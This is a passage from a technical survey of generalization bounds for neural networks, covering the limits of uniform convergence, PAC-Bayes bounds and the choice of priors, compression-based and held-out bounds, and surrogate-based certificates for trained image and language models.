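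Suppose δ is 1/4. A random sample S remains with probability at least 3/4, and so does its reversed version S′, since it has the same distribution. Both therefore remain with probability at least 1/2, so for some S, both samples remain and the classifier learned from S has a tiny true error but gets all of S′ wrong. This classifier is in the class and the bound must cover S′, so the bound must be nearly 1. Also discarding classifiers with a larger true error would not change the result.

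For any single classifier, samples like S′ are extremely unlikely, so we could discard them and lose almost no probability. But each classifier has different bad samples, and uniform convergence requires us to discard the same ones for all classifiers.

Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell which of two spheres an input was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. As the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. The boundary should run between the spheres, and near random test points it usually does, but near each training point it bulges out past the other sphere.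 They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities around the training data.

### Errors in the harmless direction

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that this argument is about the wrong kind of failure. The classifier has a low true error but a high error on S′, while a guarantee of good performance only has to rule out classifiers whose true error is much higher than their training error. In the linear example, no classifier with a tiny true error can fail in this way, because training error can't be negative and so true error exceeds it by at most a tiny amount on any sample.

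The objection is right that a guarantee needs to bound the gap in only one direction, but it doesn't provide such a bound. We know the one-sided gap is small only because we calculated the true errors from the distribution, which a learner can't do. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques control both directions at once. They also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

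Their argument also covers bounds that give each classifier a different value, including the countable-class bound that Wilson recommends. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so the countable-class bound also limits the absolute gap if we replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). In the linear example, the bound must then be close to 1 for nearly every classifier the algorithm returns. With 10,000 examples, a typical one therefore takes at least about 29,000 bits to describe under any prior fixed in advance. The noise weights make the description this long. Setting them to zero gives a classifier with a short description, a small bound and a very low true error, but it is not the one the algorithm returned.

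Wilson doesn't discuss Nagarajan and Kolter's argument. The two positions are compatible because a trained network can be nearly as accurate as a compressible one without being compressible itself.

### The surrogate defense

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, make this idea into a method. They compare the learned classifier h with a *surrogate* Q, a similar classifier that depends less on the details of the training data. On average over samples,

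gap of h = (true error of h − true error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of h)

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. In the linear example, let Q be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Q depends only on the sign of the signal weight, so it must be one of two classifiers, and the finite-class theorem limits the gap between its training and true errors to 0.015 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Q and the original classifier both have zero training error, and their true errors differ by about 0.004%.

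Negrea and colleagues work out another example, in which the inputs are random bit strings and the label depends on whether zeros or ones are in the majority. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the opposites of the training strings, in which every bit is flipped. It mislabels every string in a sample made of these opposites, so uniform convergence fails just as it did with reversed noise. To build the surrogate, they erase the first few bits of each training string and average over all their possible values. The remaining bits don't determine exactly where the learned classifier's errors are, so the surrogate is almost always right on any given opposite. With 10,000 strings of 100 bits, erasing 30 bits of each is enough to bound the learned classifier's average gap by 0.00013.

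For linear regression with noisy labels, their surrogate is what the learner would have returned without the noise. Alexander Tsigler pointed out that their original theorem for this case was missing a condition. The corrected version makes the same assumptions as an earlier analysis by Bartlett and others.

The choice of surrogate can make the method circular. If Q doesn't depend on the sample and averages over everything the algorithm might return, it satisfies uniform convergence trivially, but its training error is then, on average, the true error we wanted to bound. A useful surrogate must depend on the sample enough to have a low training error, but not so much that the gap between its training and true error is large. In these examples, finding one took detailed knowledge of the distribution. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* notes that such defenses depend on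 a surrogate or a restricted problem and don't yet give tight bounds for modern networks on real data.

### Limits for broad families of bounds

Bartlett and Long also prove a limit on one-sided bounds. They study linear regression with more features than examples, where the learner returns the smallest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. Fitting noise in this way can be harmless if new inputs never repeat training inputs. For the distributions they construct, the true error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times 1/√n.

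Suppose instead that the inputs come from a fixed list only a few times longer than the sample. Many new inputs will then have appeared exactly once in training, and on these the learner reproduces the noise in the training label, so its excess error stays above a constant. The learner returns the same weights if we merge repeated inputs and average their labels. Yet the merged sample has the same distribution as a sample from a source whose inputs never repeat.

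A bound that depends only on the weights, n and δ therefore behaves the same way for both sources. Since it must often be large for the source with repeats, it must also often be large for the source where the learner does well. The theorem assumes that the bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and doesn't get much worse when the sample grows by a factor of up to two. The theorem doesn't cover bounds that use the training data directly, since these could take the repeats into account.

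Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, allow generalization bounds to use the training data. Suppose that d equally likely inputs form a shattered set, the correct labels are random, and we have a sample of size n, at most d/2, and a classifier h that fits it. The algorithm might always return h, and h might be correct everywhere, so that its true error is 0. Or an ERM rule might have picked h at random from all the classifiers that fit the sample. Then h is wrong on about half the inputs outside the sample, and its true error is at least about (d − n)/(2d). The sample and h can be identical in both cases, so any estimate of the true error is off by at least about (d − n)/(4d) in one of them. This is 1/8 when d = 2n and nearly 1/4 when d = 20n. They prove that every estimator fails in this way for a large share of the combinations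 of algorithm and distribution.

Knowing the algorithm helps in estimating a learned function's true error, but only up to a point. In one example with 11 labels, the possible functions are weighted sums of the input's features, reduced to the remainder after division by 11. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learned function is either perfect or wrong on 10/11 of them. Any algorithm that does well when the correct function belongs to a certain preferred family will return a member of that family whenever the sample fits it, even if the correct function lies outside the family. When there are fewer examples than features, no estimator can reliably distinguish these two cases. It gets within 0.45 of the true error at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two possible values.

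These theorems concern only bounds meant to be tight for every distribution, and they don't apply to a held-out validation set. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for, but they accept that others may not think universal tightness matters. A bound can still be tight for real photographs with their true labels and loose when the labels are random. The countable-class bound behaves this way when a network compresses well.

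### The debate in 2026

Lawrence Chan reopened the discussion in April 2026 with two essays. In the first, narrated on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026)*, Chan writes that the random-label experiment arguably killed classical deep learning theory, but admits that this is an exaggeration. In the second, Chan argues that Nagarajan and Kolter then did the same to the norm-based bounds that followed. Chan concludes that a successful explanation must depend much more on the algorithm and the data, and must not rely on bounding the worst case over a class.

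Some readers replied that a standard textbook from 2014 already contained both countable-class and PAC-Bayes bounds, and that the random-label experiment refutes neither. They are right about the experiment, but Nagarajan and Kolter's argument does cover these bounds when we apply them to the exact classifier that training returns. The textbook methods therefore also need a simpler classifier near the trained one, or some other way around the problem.

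Researchers have continued in both directions. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, agree that uniform bounds over all weights are vacuous for large networks, and review work that applies worst-case bounds to smaller sets of weights that depend on the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see more promise in "learning mechanics", which studies how training unfolds and tries to predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's performance, precisely enough that experiments could prove the predictions wrong.

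## What a prior over continuous weights can and cannot do

In the countable-class bound that Wilson recommends, the penalty for each classifier depends on its probability under a prior, so a very large class need not be a problem. But a network's weights are real numbers, and a continuous prior gives every setting of the weights probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem because they apply to the average error of many nearby networks instead of the error of one. They hold for any prior that we fix before seeing the data, but it is much harder to find a prior that makes them small.

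### The price of a single classifier

The countable-class bound adds a penalty to the training error of each classifier h, which depends on its prior probability P(h):

penalty = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

If H is finite and P is uniform, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|, as in the finite-class theorem. Any other prior makes this term smaller for some classifiers and larger for others. As Alquier points out, P can't be large everywhere, because its values have to add up to 1.

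*Nonuniform Learning* (Sutherland, 2024) explains how to get such probabilities from file sizes. We need a file format in which no valid file is the beginning of another, and we give each file of b bits the probability 2^(−b). These probabilities add up to at most 1 because 2^(−b) is the chance that a sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, begins with a given file of b bits, and no sequence can begin with two different files.

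At 16 bits per weight, ResNet-50 takes up 51 megabytes. Suppose someone compresses it to 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits, which is about one bit for every 64 weights. Then ln(1/P(h)) is 400,000 × ln 2, or about 277,000. With 1.28 million training images, the penalty is √(277,000/2,562,000), or about 0.33. If the compressed network mislabels 30% of the training images, its true error is at most 63%. This bound is loose, but it is well below the 99.9% error of random guessing.

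Now suppose P is a bell curve over each weight. Any exact weight vector has probability zero, so ln(1/P(h)) and the bound are infinite for every network. We could round the weights to a grid, but if we give all the grid points similar probabilities, the bound is about the same as the one from counting bits, which was 10.5 for ResNet-50.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

Although a single point has probability zero, a region around it does not. We therefore let training choose a probability distribution Q over weights, and draw new weights from Q for every prediction. The training error and true error of Q are averages over these draws. People call Q the *posterior*, but it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2022) gives the classical bound, which David McAllester introduced in 1998. With probability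 at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

KL(Q‖P) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If q and p are the densities of Q and P, it is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. Suppose P is uniform over a box and Q is uniform over a region R of the box with a thousandth of its volume. Then q is 1,000 times p throughout R, and the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. In this case, the divergence equals ln(1/P(R)), the counterpart for a region of ln(1/P(h)) for a single classifier. The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set that has zero probability under P, such as a single point under a smooth prior.

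The proof has three steps. First, for fixed weights w, let gap(w) be the true error minus the training error. The exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for any λ > 0, the average of exp(λ · gap(w)) over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

Next, we average this over weights drawn from P. Since P doesn't depend on the sample, we can average over weights first and samples second. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(λ · gap(w)) over P is at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.

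Finally, we switch from P to Q. For any function f of the weights,

average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^f over P )

This holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Taking f to be λ times the gap gives

average gap over Q ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n)

The best λ would give √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ), but that λ depends on Q, and we have to fix λ in advance. McAllester's version has no λ, but it has the larger term ln(n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

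*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains why this works for uncountable classes. The proof needs a probabilistic bound on only one quantity, the average over P. The last step then holds for every Q with no added probability of failure, so no union bound is needed.

### Gaussian weights on ResNet-50

P and Q are usually both Gaussian, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) gives their divergence as D²/(2σ²), where D is the distance between the two centers. If Q has a smaller standard deviation s, Alquier's formula adds ½(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1) for each weight. The table applies these formulas to ResNet-50, with a prior standard deviation of 0.01.

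| Each weight moves by | Noise in Q | Divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 12.8 million | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 128,000 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 46 million | 4.2 |

In the last row, training hasn't moved the center, so the penalty comes entirely from specifying the weights ten times more precisely than the prior does. As the noise in Q shrinks to zero, Q approaches a single weight vector and its divergence from the prior goes to infinity.

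The penalty of 0.22 is useful only if the network still works when the noise is added to its weights. In the second row, the center of Q is about 5 units from the center of P, while the noise on all 25.6 million weights has a total length of about 50 units. The network therefore has to tolerate random changes about ten times larger than the change it learned. The penalty is roughly D/(2σ√n), so raising σ would lower it further, but at some point the noise would make the training error too high. Networks in wide, flat regions of low error can tolerate more noise, which is why researchers often use PAC-Bayes bounds to argue that flatness helps generalization.

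*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) explains that the square-root form of the bound is needlessly loose when the training error is close to zero. A sharper form limits the divergence between two biased coins, one with the training error as its bias and the other with the true error. For the second row of the table, this form lowers the upper bound on the true error from 0.22 to 0.095 when the training error is 0, but only from 0.42 to 0.41 when the training error is 0.2.

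### Valid priors and useful priors

The theorem requires only that P not depend on the sample. P doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and the training algorithm doesn't have to use it. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an analytical device. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) states that "every valid prior yields a valid bound." For example, a prior centered on weights that all equal 7 gives a valid but useless bound.

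A "meaningful" prior must therefore put enough probability near the weights that training finds. Dziugaite and colleagues write that the prior must in essence predict the posterior. For ResNet-50, a penalty of 0.1 requires a divergence of at most about 25,600, or 0.001 per weight. If P and Q were both uniform over boxes, the range of each weight under Q would have to be, on average, 99.9% of its range under P. On average, training could thus determine almost nothing about each weight.

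The bound doesn't determine which functions to prefer either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that applying the same invertible transformation to P and Q leaves the divergence unchanged. Similarly, they prove that permuting the labels separately on every input leaves the Natarajan and DS dimensions unchanged. A class of sensible image classifiers therefore has the same dimension as the class we get by swapping "tench" and "goldfish" in their outputs on an arbitrary set of photographs. In both cases, we have to supply the preference for sensible classifiers ourselves.

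For some learnable classes, no choice of prior can guarantee a useful PAC-Bayes bound. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) cites a theorem of Roi Livni and Shay Moran about one such class, thresholds on the whole numbers, which has VC dimension 1. They proved that for every learning rule there is a distribution on which the bound is vacuous, even if we choose the prior with full knowledge of that distribution.

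*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) gets around this by weakening the requirement on the prior. Its "almost exchangeable" prior may depend on the training sample and a ghost sample together, as long as it doesn't depend on which member of each pair is the training example. For every class of VC dimension d, some ERM rule has a divergence of at most d·ln(2n). For thresholds and n = 10,000 examples, this bound is about 9.9. The bound resembles the logarithm of the number of labelings in the ghost-sample proof, so it doesn't help with networks whose VC dimension is larger than n.

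### Why weights are the wrong coordinates

We can't express ignorance by making all weights equally likely, because there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded range. If all intervals of length 1 had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if they all had probability zero, the total would be zero. We can use a uniform prior over a large box instead, but its size matters. Doubling the range of every weight adds ln 2 per weight to the divergence of any Q inside the smaller box. For ResNet-50 this adds 17.7 million, which on its own gives a penalty of 2.6.

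Another problem is that different weights can compute the same function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that has one ReLU and two weights, w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 doesn't change the output for any x. If P has center (0, 0), Q has center (1, 1), and both have standard deviation 1, the divergence is 1. Rescaling every network drawn from Q in this way gives the same functions with the same probabilities, but raises the divergence to about 99.

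Rescaling P as well would bring the divergence back to 1, as *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) proves for invertible transformations in general. But P is fixed before training, and training affects the size of the weights in each layer. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore rescale Q. Since the bound holds for every Q at once, we can look for the rescaling with the smallest divergence after seeing the data. For Gaussian priors centered at zero, they give an algorithm that always finds this rescaling. In their tests, the algorithm typically halved the bound.

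We can also reorder the units in a layer, together with their weights, without changing the function. ResNet-50 has roughly 10^25,600 such orderings. A prior that is symmetric between them spreads its probability over all the reordered copies of a network, while an ordinary Gaussian Q is concentrated around only one. Averaging Q over all the copies would lower the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number, about 59,000. This is less than 0.5% of a divergence of 12.8 million, but almost half of a divergence of 128,000.

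Ideally, we would compare the distributions of functions that P and Q produce, since the error depends only on the function. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove that the divergence between these distributions is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions. But it is hard to compute. Even in the network with two weights, the output depends on the product w₁w₂, and a product of two independent Gaussians isn't Gaussian. In a deep network, the signal along each path is multiplied by many weights, and different paths share some of them. Rouchouse and colleagues conclude that the exact divergence is intractable even for distributions that are defined only up to rescaling.

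### Centering the prior on the starting weights

Training usually starts from random weights, which don't depend on the data, so we can use them as the center of P. The penalty then depends on how far training moves the weights instead of on how large they are. We also have to choose σ in advance, but we can list T priors with different values of σ and apply the union bound to them. This adds only ln T to the divergence, or about 4.6 for a hundred priors.

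The objection is that training may move the weights too far. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on handwritten digits, the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. For a fixed σ, the penalty is proportional to this distance divided by √n. Using 16 times as much data would therefore lower the penalty by at most about a quarter, whereas the test error fell by 70%.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

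*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out that P has to be independent only of the examples on which we measure the training error of Q. We can therefore train a network on the first m examples, center P on it, continue training on all n, and compute the bound from the other n − m. If m is half of n, the penalty rises by 41% for the same distance, so the split is worthwhile if it shortens the distance by more than 29%.

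Dziugaite and colleagues show that such a split can be necessary. For a fixed learning rule and a simple version of the bound, the best prior that doesn't depend on the data is the average of Q over all possible samples. They call this the *oracle* prior, since calculating it requires knowing the distribution. They then modify Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, in which noise from the training inputs accumulates in the weights, so that the learner multiplies the t-th example by 1/t. With 100 examples, even the oracle prior gives a vacuous bound. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the bound falls to about 0.15, because those examples contribute 98% of the variance of the accumulated noise.

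However, a network trained on the first part of the data might already be accurate, and we could test it on the rest. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) compares bounds with learned priors to the Hoeffding bound from such a test, which has no divergence term. It argues that only a prior independent of the data can explain generalization for the whole learning process. A learned prior does not explain why the first stage of training succeeded.

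The PAC-Bayes bound can even be looser than a plain test-set bound. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero, but the term ln(n/δ) remains. With 100 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the classical PAC-Bayes penalty is 0.20 and Hoeffding's is 0.12. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) lists as an open problem whether any PAC-Bayes bound can smoothly approach the best test-set bound as Q approaches P.

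These criticisms matter less if the goal is a certificate for a particular network, because it then makes no difference which part of the data provides the explanation.

### Code-length priors

We can also return to a countable class and give more probability to networks with short descriptions. Zhou and colleagues put all of Q on a single compressed network, which makes the PAC-Bayes bound essentially the weighted union bound. Wilson adds that the length of a network's shortest description is uncomputable but is at most the size of the stored file. Anything that doesn't depend on the data, such as the code that defines the architecture, can be part of the description language, so it doesn't add to the description's length.

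The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the language. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions that map the integers 0 through 18 to the same set. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The function f(x) = x fits and gives f(0) = 0. The function f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19 also fits, but gives f(0) = 9. We would call the first simpler, but in a language where every description starts from x³ − 4x² and adds a linear term, the second is as short as the first is in ordinary notation. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity in some language.

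Sutherland requires us to choose the language before seeing the data, and compares this to contests for the shortest program, which by default ban languages written after the contest started. This makes the bound valid, but the language could still be a poor choice. Wilson responds with the *invariance theorem*, under which switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a compiler, whatever the data are. That difference matters little for very large data sets, but for ResNet-50, a 50-kilobyte compiler would raise the penalty of the 50-kilobyte network from 0.33 to 0.47.

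Whether one language suits many problems is partly an empirical question, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that one does. It reports that a single prior favoring low complexity was enough for good bounds on a wide variety of problems, and attributes this to the low complexity of real data. This is evidence against the widespread view that good bounds need a prior tailored to each problem. Ebtekar and colleagues also favor short programs, but they measure length relative to the information the learner already has, because they see no way to define simplicity in absolute terms.

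A code-length bound also covers only the compressed network, not the one that training produced.

### Priors over functions

In the 1990s, Radford Neal argued that a prior over a network's weights has no direct meaning, and that what matters is the prior over functions it implies. He showed that we can calculate this prior for a wide network with one hidden layer. If the layer has u units and we draw all the weights independently, giving the output weights mean 0 and variance proportional to 1/u, then the output on any input is a sum of u small independent terms. As u grows, the central limit theorem makes the outputs on any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian. The prior over functions therefore approaches a Gaussian process with mean 0, which is determined by the covariance between the outputs on each pair of inputs.

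For example, suppose the earlier network, which classifies papayas by their softness relative to the average, has infinitely many ReLUs. A ReLU with a positive input weight responds only to papayas softer than average, and one with a negative input weight only to harder ones. The outputs for a soft and a hard papaya are therefore independent, and each is positive with probability 1/2. All the softer papayas get the same label, and so do all the harder ones. The prior therefore gives probability 1/4 to each of just four functions, even though the network has infinitely many weights.

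Valle-Pérez and Louis turn such priors into a bound. Let P(S) be the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training sample S perfectly. This is the *marginal likelihood* of S. Suppose the learner draws a function from the prior and keeps it only if it fits S. For the functions that fit, this makes Q larger than P by a factor of 1/P(S), so the divergence is ln(1/P(S)). They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over samples, all but a fraction γ of the learner's draws have a true error ε that satisfies

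−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

The theorem is for two labels and assumes that some function in the class makes no errors. The number of weights doesn't appear in its bound. If 1,000 papayas are tasty exactly when they are softer than average, P(S) is 1/4, and for δ = γ = 0.05 the true error is below 1.4%.

For deep networks, they approximate P(S) with Gaussian processes. They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, with the categories merged into two labels. The bound increased when they corrupted labels, and it fell with more data at roughly the same rate as the test error. They also prove that if the error falls as a power of n, the bound is within a constant factor of the error for large enough n.

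The approximations are a weak point, because the method used to estimate P(S) seems to introduce systematic errors. The theorem also applies to random draws from the prior, not to ordinary training. *Position* (2025) rightly notes that the bound therefore depends on the architecture and the data, but not on the path training takes through the weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) gives an extreme case. If we add deliberately mislabeled examples to the training data, we can find a network that still fits S but has a much larger true error. The bound stays the same because P(S) hasn't changed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since such networks can be rare among random draws, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the network an optimizer returns.

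*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains how a flat prior over weights can favor simple functions. Suppose programs are written as strings of C bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END". A string picked uniformly at random encodes a given program of b bits, including "END", with probability at least 2^(−b), because the remaining bits can be anything. A uniform distribution over strings therefore makes short programs far more likely than long ones.

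In a network, unused units correspond to the ignored bits. Suppose a narrow "teacher" network with 10 hidden units and 100 inputs generates the labels. The learner has 1,000 hidden units and draws every weight uniformly from 256 values, one of which is zero. It matches the teacher if 10 of its units copy the teacher's units and the other 990 have output weights of zero, whatever their input weights. This fixes only 2,000 of the 101,000 weights, so a random network computes the teacher's function with probability p of at least 256^(−2,000).

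The learner draws networks until one fits all the training data. It needs about 1/p draws at most, since by then it will probably have drawn a copy of the teacher. In effect, it chooses from a finite class of about 1/p networks drawn before it saw the data. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for a true error below ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 222,000 examples. The finite-class theorem, which counts all 101,000 weights, requires 11.2 million.

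No one could run this procedure at scale, because it might take 256^2,000 attempts. Buzaglo and colleagues cite small experiments in which random networks that fit the data generalized as well as trained ones, which suggests that the result may be relevant to ordinary training too. But the theorem assumes noiseless labels and a teacher much narrower than the learner. To get a number for ResNet-50, we would need a lower limit on p, which requires knowing something about a small network that labels every photograph correctly.

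## Which bounds can be evaluated on real models

A held-out test set gives the simplest useful bound, and usually the tightest. For ResNet-50, Hoeffding's inequality and the 50,000 validation images already gave us a margin of 0.6 percentage points. This bound requires no dimension or prior because it covers only one classifier, fixed before anyone tests it on those images.

Most other bounds with useful values either contain a held-out test somewhere or apply to a different network from the one we trained.

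### Testing on untouched data

Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error rate near one half, where chance variation is largest, so it is loose for accurate networks. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) instead uses the exact *binomial tail inversion*, which is the largest true error at which a network would still have probability at least δ of making as few mistakes as it did. Suppose a network misclassifies 60 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a measured error of 0.6%. With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error to 1.8%, and the exact method to 0.74%.

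Hoeffding's bound requires labeled data that we can't use for training. Reducing its margin to 0.1 percentage points would take 1.8 million images, more than the ImageNet training set contains.

A held-out bound also doesn't explain why a network is accurate. We would do the same calculation for a network trained on random labels, and correctly find that the network is useless. Apart from the held-out error, nothing in the calculation depends on the weights, the training data or the architecture, and we can't do it until training is over.

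### Reusing the test set

Testing many finished networks and keeping the best weakens the guarantee only a little. The guarantee weakens more when people can use earlier test scores to design each new network.

Suppose someone has 50,000 held-out papayas and creates 1,000 classifiers by flipping coins. They test each classifier, and if it gets fewer than half of the papayas right, they reverse all its predictions. Then they combine the 1,000 classifiers by majority vote. Each is now right on slightly more than half of these papayas, and voting adds up these small advantages. The vote's measured error will be about 45.5%, although its true error is 50%.

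We can still bound the error by counting the classifiers that such a process could end with. Here, each test revealed one bit, whether the score was below half, so once the coin flips are fixed there are at most 2^1,000 possible final classifiers. The finite-class theorem then gives a margin of 8.3 points. If each step could depend on the exact score, which has 50,001 possible values, the margin would be 33 points. Revealing test scores less often or less precisely therefore gives a smaller margin.

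### Noisy and compressed networks

Training-set bounds let us train on all the labeled data. They also connect the generalization gap to a property of the network, such as its tolerance of noise or its compressed size. But most of the non-vacuous bounds apply to a modified network.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy added Gaussian noise to the weights of a small network and trained it to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. The task was to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting bound as about 17% and the test error as about 2.5%. The bound applies only to the noisy network trained this way.

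Zhou and colleagues instead trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for digits, in the ordinary way and then compressed it. They removed 98.5% of its weights and stored the rest with four bits each. They also added noise to the remaining weights, which reduced the effective size of the file because a network that tolerates noise doesn't need exact weights. The effective size was 6.2 kilobytes, and the bound on the error was 46%.

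The ImageNet bound is for MobileNet, an architecture designed to be small. With two-thirds of its weights removed, the network mislabeled 40% of the validation images. Its effective size was 350 kilobytes, and the bound on its error was 96.5%, slightly better than the 99.9% error of random guessing. Getting below 100% required a sharper formula than the square-root one, which would add a penalty of 88 percentage points for 350 kilobytes to the noisy network's 35% training error, giving a bound of 123%. If a prediction counts as correct when the right label is among the network's top five guesses, the bound is 89%.

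*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) improved on this by training only a small number of values. A fixed random projection turns these values into changes to all the weights, so the file stores only the values, rounded to a few levels. Göring and colleagues list bounds of 11.6% for LeNet-5 on MNIST, 58.2% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% for one on CIFAR-100. Random guessing among CIFAR-100's 100 labels has an error of 99%, so the 94.6% bound is narrowly non-vacuous, although Göring and colleagues write that they know of no earlier non-vacuous bound for that dataset.

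For noisy networks, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had lowered the MNIST bound to about 2.3% by 2021, with a test error of about 1.4%. Larger networks may not tolerate enough noise for such a bound. The penalty of 0.22 that we calculated for ResNet-50 in the last section assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight. When Göring and colleagues added this much noise to a smaller network, ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%, whereas such networks get about 95% without noise.

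In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models. They combined the random projection with *low-rank adapters*, which change a large weight matrix by adding a product of two much smaller ones. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's predictions. It has no upper limit because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, so they capped it by mixing the predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Neighboring tokens aren't independent, so the examples are whole stretches of text drawn at random. A later paper by the same group treats single tokens as the data points instead. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, object that such heavy compression makes the language model substantially worse, so the bound covers a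 model that nobody would choose to use.

### Borrowing a guarantee from a surrogate

If two classifiers give different labels to 3% of new inputs, their true errors differ by at most 3 percentage points. We can measure the disagreement without knowing any correct labels. Bazinet and colleagues use this to bound the error of an ordinary trained network. They train a second network, the *surrogate*, for which they can prove a good bound. They run both networks on unlabeled examples that neither has seen, count the disagreements, and use the binomial tail inversion to get an upper limit on the disagreement rate for new inputs. The trained network's error is at most the surrogate's bound plus this limit.

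The guarantee covers the network that people would use and makes no assumptions about the architecture or the training method. Unlike the surrogates in the defense of uniform convergence, this method doesn't require any knowledge of the distribution, but it does need unlabeled examples from the same source as the training data. The table shows the 99% confidence bounds for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

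| How they certified the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset for training, the rest for testing | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn, which selects a small training subset | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| *Measured error of the network itself* | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Bazinet and colleagues trained their best surrogate on a random part of the labeled data and tested it on the rest, so its guarantee is a held-out bound. Most of the accuracy of the compression and PAC-Bayes surrogates also comes from held-out data. For CIFAR-10, they first trained the compressed surrogate on half of the training set and calculated its bound on the other half. They only had to compress an update of about 30 bytes, which they say improved the network marginally, if at all. For the PAC-Bayes surrogate, they first trained on 60% or 70% of the data, and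 the final divergence from the prior was only 1.6.

The experiment set aside 9,000 training images and ignored their labels to use them as unlabeled examples. If we use the labels and assume the same error of 5.8% on these images, the binomial tail inversion gives a bound of about 6.4%, much better than 17.4%. The method is therefore worthwhile when unlabeled data are plentiful and labels are scarce. The trained network can then learn from every labeled example, and only the surrogate has to do without some.

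They also tested two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They measured the Huber loss, which is smoother than the error rate and has a maximum of 0.18 here. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 but a bound of 0.152, because the surrogate had to be so small that it performed much worse.

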